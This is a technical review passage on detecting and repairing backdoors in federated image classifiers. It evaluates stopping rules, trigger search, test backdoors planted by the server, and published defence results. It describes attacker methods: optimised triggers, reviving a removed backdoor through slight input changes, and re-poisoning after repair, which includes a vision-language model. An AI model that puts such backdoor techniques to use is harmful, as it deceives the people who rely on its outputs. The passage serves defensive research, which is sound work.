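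Attackers can adapt their triggers as well as their updates. The pixel and blended triggers in the combined tests are fixed patterns, but Dao and colleagues also tested triggers that the attacker optimises against the global model. One of these attacks, IBA, reached an ASR of 100% under Krum. Its trigger worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any malicious client had sent a poisoned update, because it exploits features that the model learned for the target class through benign training. At that point $\delta$ is zero and the attack is already above the 50% line, so there is no malicious update for a robust rule to reject and no planted behaviour for 2,000 clean images to remove.

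## Checking the repair when the trigger is unknown

Researchers can measure the attack success rate (ASR) because they planted the backdoor. A server's operator doesn't know the trigger, the attacker's chosen output, or even whether there is a backdoor.

A server that doesn't know the trigger can measure accuracy on clean images, but a successful attack leaves that almost unchanged. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, rule out validation accuracy as a way to detect backdoors for this reason. Accuracy can still help the server decide when to stop a repair, and it shows how much damage the repair did. To learn anything about the backdoor, the server has to search for a trigger or test its repair on a backdoor it planted itself.

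### Stopping at the highest accuracy

Fenaux and colleagues propose a stopping rule for clipped super-fine-tuning (CSFT). The server makes 100 passes over the clean set and keeps the most accurate model from the tenth pass onwards. They tested the rule on models trained with FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 malicious clients. In all 12 cases, the model from the most accurate pass had an attack success rate (ASR) below 50%, so they conclude that a server can stop at the right time without knowing the ASR.

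That result was almost guaranteed. The two passes are the same by definition whenever the ASR at the accuracy peak is below 50%, even at 49%. The accuracy peak always came in the last ten passes, when the model hardly changes, and these three defences ended the repair with an average ASR below 50%.

The server can't tell from the rule whether the repair worked. When Fenaux and colleagues repaired models trained without a robust aggregation rule, accuracy and ASR also levelled off at the same time, but ASR was still high. The table compares four CIFAR-10 models, each trained with eight malicious clients and repaired with 2,000 clean images.

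| Rule during training | Accuracy after repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.15% | 98.70% |
| Multi-Metrics | 79.56% | 35.51% |
| Krum | 76.03% | 26.87% |
| FLAME | 74.86% | 13.66% |

A server that picked the most accurate of these four would get the one with an almost intact backdoor.

The ten-pass minimum matters for a similar reason. The Krum model's accuracy was 79.90% before repair, so a rule that kept the most accurate model would have kept the unrepaired one. A server also shouldn't choose its learning rate or clipping threshold by accuracy alone, because the gentlest setting would often have the highest accuracy and would probably remove the least of the backdoor.

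Fenaux and colleagues don't say which images they used to find the most accurate pass. The fine-tuning images would be a poor choice because the model memorises them, and they don't mention holding back any of the clean set. They probably used CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, five times the size of the clean set and more than a real server would have. A server may not need extra images to decide when to stop, though. If accuracy always peaks in the last ten passes, using the model from pass 100 should lose very little accuracy.

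### What held-back images cost

The server still needs some held-back images to find out whether the repaired model is good enough to use. If its true accuracy is $p$ and the server tests it on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 76% accuracy, this gives:

| Held-back images | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.4 points |
| 500 | ±3.7 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.9 points |

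A server with 2,000 clean images would have to hold back all of them from the repair to get the smallest margin of error. In the tests of different clean-set sizes, accuracy rose by 0.84 points per 100 added images between 500 and 2,000 images, and by 0.08 points per 100 after that. If the gain per image shrinks steadily as the set grows, holding back 500 images and repairing the model with the other 1,500 would lower accuracy by between 0.4 and 4.2 points. That loss could be as large as the uncertainty that remains in the server's measurement.

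Even 500 images leave 50 per class, which gives each class's accuracy a margin of error of about 12 points. The repair could therefore badly reduce accuracy on one class without the server detecting it. With only 100 held-back images, a server could detect a collapsed model but little else.

Testing the old and new models on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the repair turns 8% of answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, a net loss of four points in accuracy. With 500 images, the margin of error on that loss is about 3.0 points, compared with 5.1 if the server used a separate set of 500 images for each model.

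Cross-validation lets the server use every image for both repair and testing. The server divides its 2,000 images into four groups and repairs four copies of the model, leaving out a different group each time. It tests each copy on the group left out of that copy's repair. Then it repairs the original model with all 2,000 images and the same settings. The server never tests this final model on new images, but the model's accuracy should be close to the average of the four copies, or slightly higher. The extra repairs take little computation compared with federated training.

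### Searching for a trigger

Xiang and colleagues use clean images to work out what a trigger might look like. For every pair of classes, a source $s$ and a target $t$, they look for the smallest change $v$ that moves most images of the first class into the second:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathbf 1\big[f(x+v)=t\big]\ \ge\ \pi$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of clean images from class $s$, $f$ is the model's prediction, and $\pi$ is the share of images that must change class. Without a backdoor, a single change has to be large to work on nearly all the images of a class. A backdoor lets a small change work for the attacked pair of classes, because the trigger itself is enough. A statistical test then flags any pair whose change is unusually small, allowing for classes that the model often confuses anyway.

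The search needs clean images from every class. It also takes more work with more classes, because the number of class pairs to search rises from 90 for ten classes to 1,806 for GTSRB's 43.

Too few images per class would make the test unreliable. Xiang and colleagues' test depends on $v$ having to be much larger to change the model's prediction for a whole class than for a single image. With only a few images per class, every search is closer to the single-image case, and ordinary pairs may need almost as small a change as the attacked one. Holding back 500 images gives 50 per class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 12 on GTSRB.

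If the server finds a likely trigger, Xiang and colleagues suggest adding the pattern to clean images, keeping their correct labels and fine-tuning the model on them. The clean set would then contain examples that directly contradict the backdoor.

Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, particularly after a repair. Suppose $\pi$ is 0.9 and the repair has reduced the ASR to 35%. The real trigger now changes only 35% of the images, so it no longer satisfies the condition, and the search needs a larger change. The attacked pair may then look normal even though the trigger still sometimes works. Setting $\pi$ to 0.3 would help, but more ordinary pairs would then need only small changes, which could cause false alarms.

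Detectors also don't cover every trigger. Xiang and colleagues designed their method for changes too faint for people to see, not for visible objects such as a pair of glasses or a bird in the sky. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested three other detectors, including Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger-reconstruction method. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks on several types of network but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack, even when it succeeded.

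### Planting a known backdoor

The server can also test the repair on a trigger that it chose. It copies the global model, adds a small pattern and a wrong label to some of its clean images, and trains the copy on the full set. Once the pattern reliably produces the wrong label, the server repairs the copy exactly as it plans to repair the real model, and measures the ASR on held-back images.

Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) takes no extra clean data. The server can add the pattern to the images it held back for measuring accuracy, leaving out those that already belong to the target class. On CIFAR-10, 500 held-back images include about 450 from other classes, enough to measure an ASR of 35% to within about 4.4 points.

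If the planted backdoor survives, the repair is probably too weak. The server can raise the clipping threshold or the learning rate and try again on a fresh copy, using the ASR to choose the settings. The server has no other direct way to tune the repair for removal.

A repair that removes the planted backdoor may still leave the real one, because the server added its backdoor quickly to a finished model, while the real attacker may have taken part in every round. In the tests with plain averaging, CSFT removed most of the model-replacement backdoor but left the baseline attack almost intact. A server that had planted a backdoor similar to the model-replacement one would therefore have approved a repair that barely affected the baseline attack.

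A more realistic test would have a fake malicious client plant the pattern throughout federated training. But this would put the pattern in the real model, and if the repair failed, the model would be left with the server's backdoor as well as the attacker's. Simulating a whole federation with public images, as researchers do in their experiments, is safer. A server that can't do this has to rely on published results.

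### Faults in published tests

Published results are often a poor guide to how a defence will perform elsewhere. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They write in their introduction that more than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion they make the much stronger claim that these defences were evaluated only on those two datasets. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

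A defence's results can depend heavily on the dataset. Meta-Sift, which picks out clean examples from a poisoned pool, reached roughly 66% to 80% accuracy on ImageNet-1K with an ASR of at most about 1%, but its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was between 9% and 13%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so better tuning might have helped. But they also found that most papers give no clear strategy for choosing settings against an unknown attack, which a server has to do.

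They repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times for each defence. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. The MNIST experiments of Fenaux and colleagues, with Krum and eight malicious clients, may show a similar effect. The ASR after repair was 23.91% in the first version of their paper and 11.68% in the later one, while accuracy changed only from 97.90% to 97.80%, though the settings may also have changed between versions. Either way, a server that measured only accuracy could not have detected that the ASR was about twice as high after one repair as after the other.

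Defences can also harm models that have no backdoor. On unattacked CIFAR-100 models, average accuracy after the defence ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%, depending on the method. A server that repairs every model as a precaution will often reduce the accuracy of models that had no backdoor.

By these standards, the federated tests by Fenaux and colleagues are better than most in one respect, because their attackers know the defence. But both datasets are among the easy ones, and the triggers were fixed patterns. Fenaux and colleagues also argue that a defence that beats the strongest attacker will beat weaker ones, but Abad and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold. In their CIFAR-100 tests, one defence left an average ASR of 93.8% against BadNets, the simplest attack they tried.

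Fenaux and colleagues also tested four weaker, existing attacks against their three best combined defences, with eight malicious clients. In 11 of the 12 tests, the ASR after repair was between 3.10% and 4.04%, about what ordinary mistakes would produce. The exception was model replacement against Krum, at 21.69%.

### When a removed backdoor comes back

A backdoor came back quickly after super-fine-tuning, and the same happens after other repairs. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired models for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the original trigger (fewer than 50 for a CIFAR-10 model whose original training data were 10% poisoned). Models repaired with any of the ordinary methods they tested, including sharpness-aware fine-tuning, quickly regained a high ASR. For two of the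 best methods, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning, the ASR rose by about 82 and 85 points on average. Models that had never had a backdoor didn't learn one from the same training.

With one kind of repair, the ASR did stay low after the extra training. Min and colleagues fine-tuned these models on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. A server can't do this without the trigger, but using a good reconstruction of it might work nearly as well.

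To explain the difference, they looked at models on the straight line between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones. Ordinary repairs lowered the ASR but stopped close to the part of the line where it is high, so a little training could push the model back. The repair with real triggers moved the model further from that part. Blending the repaired weights with the old ones moves the model back along the same line, which is another reason to be careful about it.

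Min and colleagues also found a way to revive a backdoor without changing the repaired model. They trained a small network to change each image slightly so that the repaired model would respond as if it had relearned the trigger. Training this network requires a copy of the repaired model that has relearned the trigger. If the server in a federation sends the repaired weights to its clients, an attacker among them could make this copy privately and would not have to submit another malicious update.

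Backdoors return quickly in larger models too. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that, after two existing pruning-based repairs, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR in a model that handles both images and text. The backdoor returned much more slowly after the paper's own repair, which removes particular directions from the model's weights. But the comparison doesn't include a model that never had a backdoor, so it is unclear whether the slower return means the backdoor was gone.

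These models were all trained centrally, but the results suggest that continuing federated training after a repair is risky. If one of 20 equal clients puts the trigger on all its images, 5% of the federation's data is poisoned. Min and colleagues could have used at most about that share in the CIFAR-10 case above, and they needed only five passes over 1,000 images. Averaging would slow the attacker down, though perhaps only by a few rounds. Wu and colleagues' pruning experiments provide some federated evidence, since including more client training in the repair left more of the backdoor in place.

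A robust aggregation rule may be less effective at preventing a backdoor from returning after repair. If small changes to the model are enough to restore the backdoor, malicious updates can stay close to the honest ones, where robust rules are weakest. The server should repair the model again after any further training with untrusted clients, before anyone uses it. It can use the same clean set each time.
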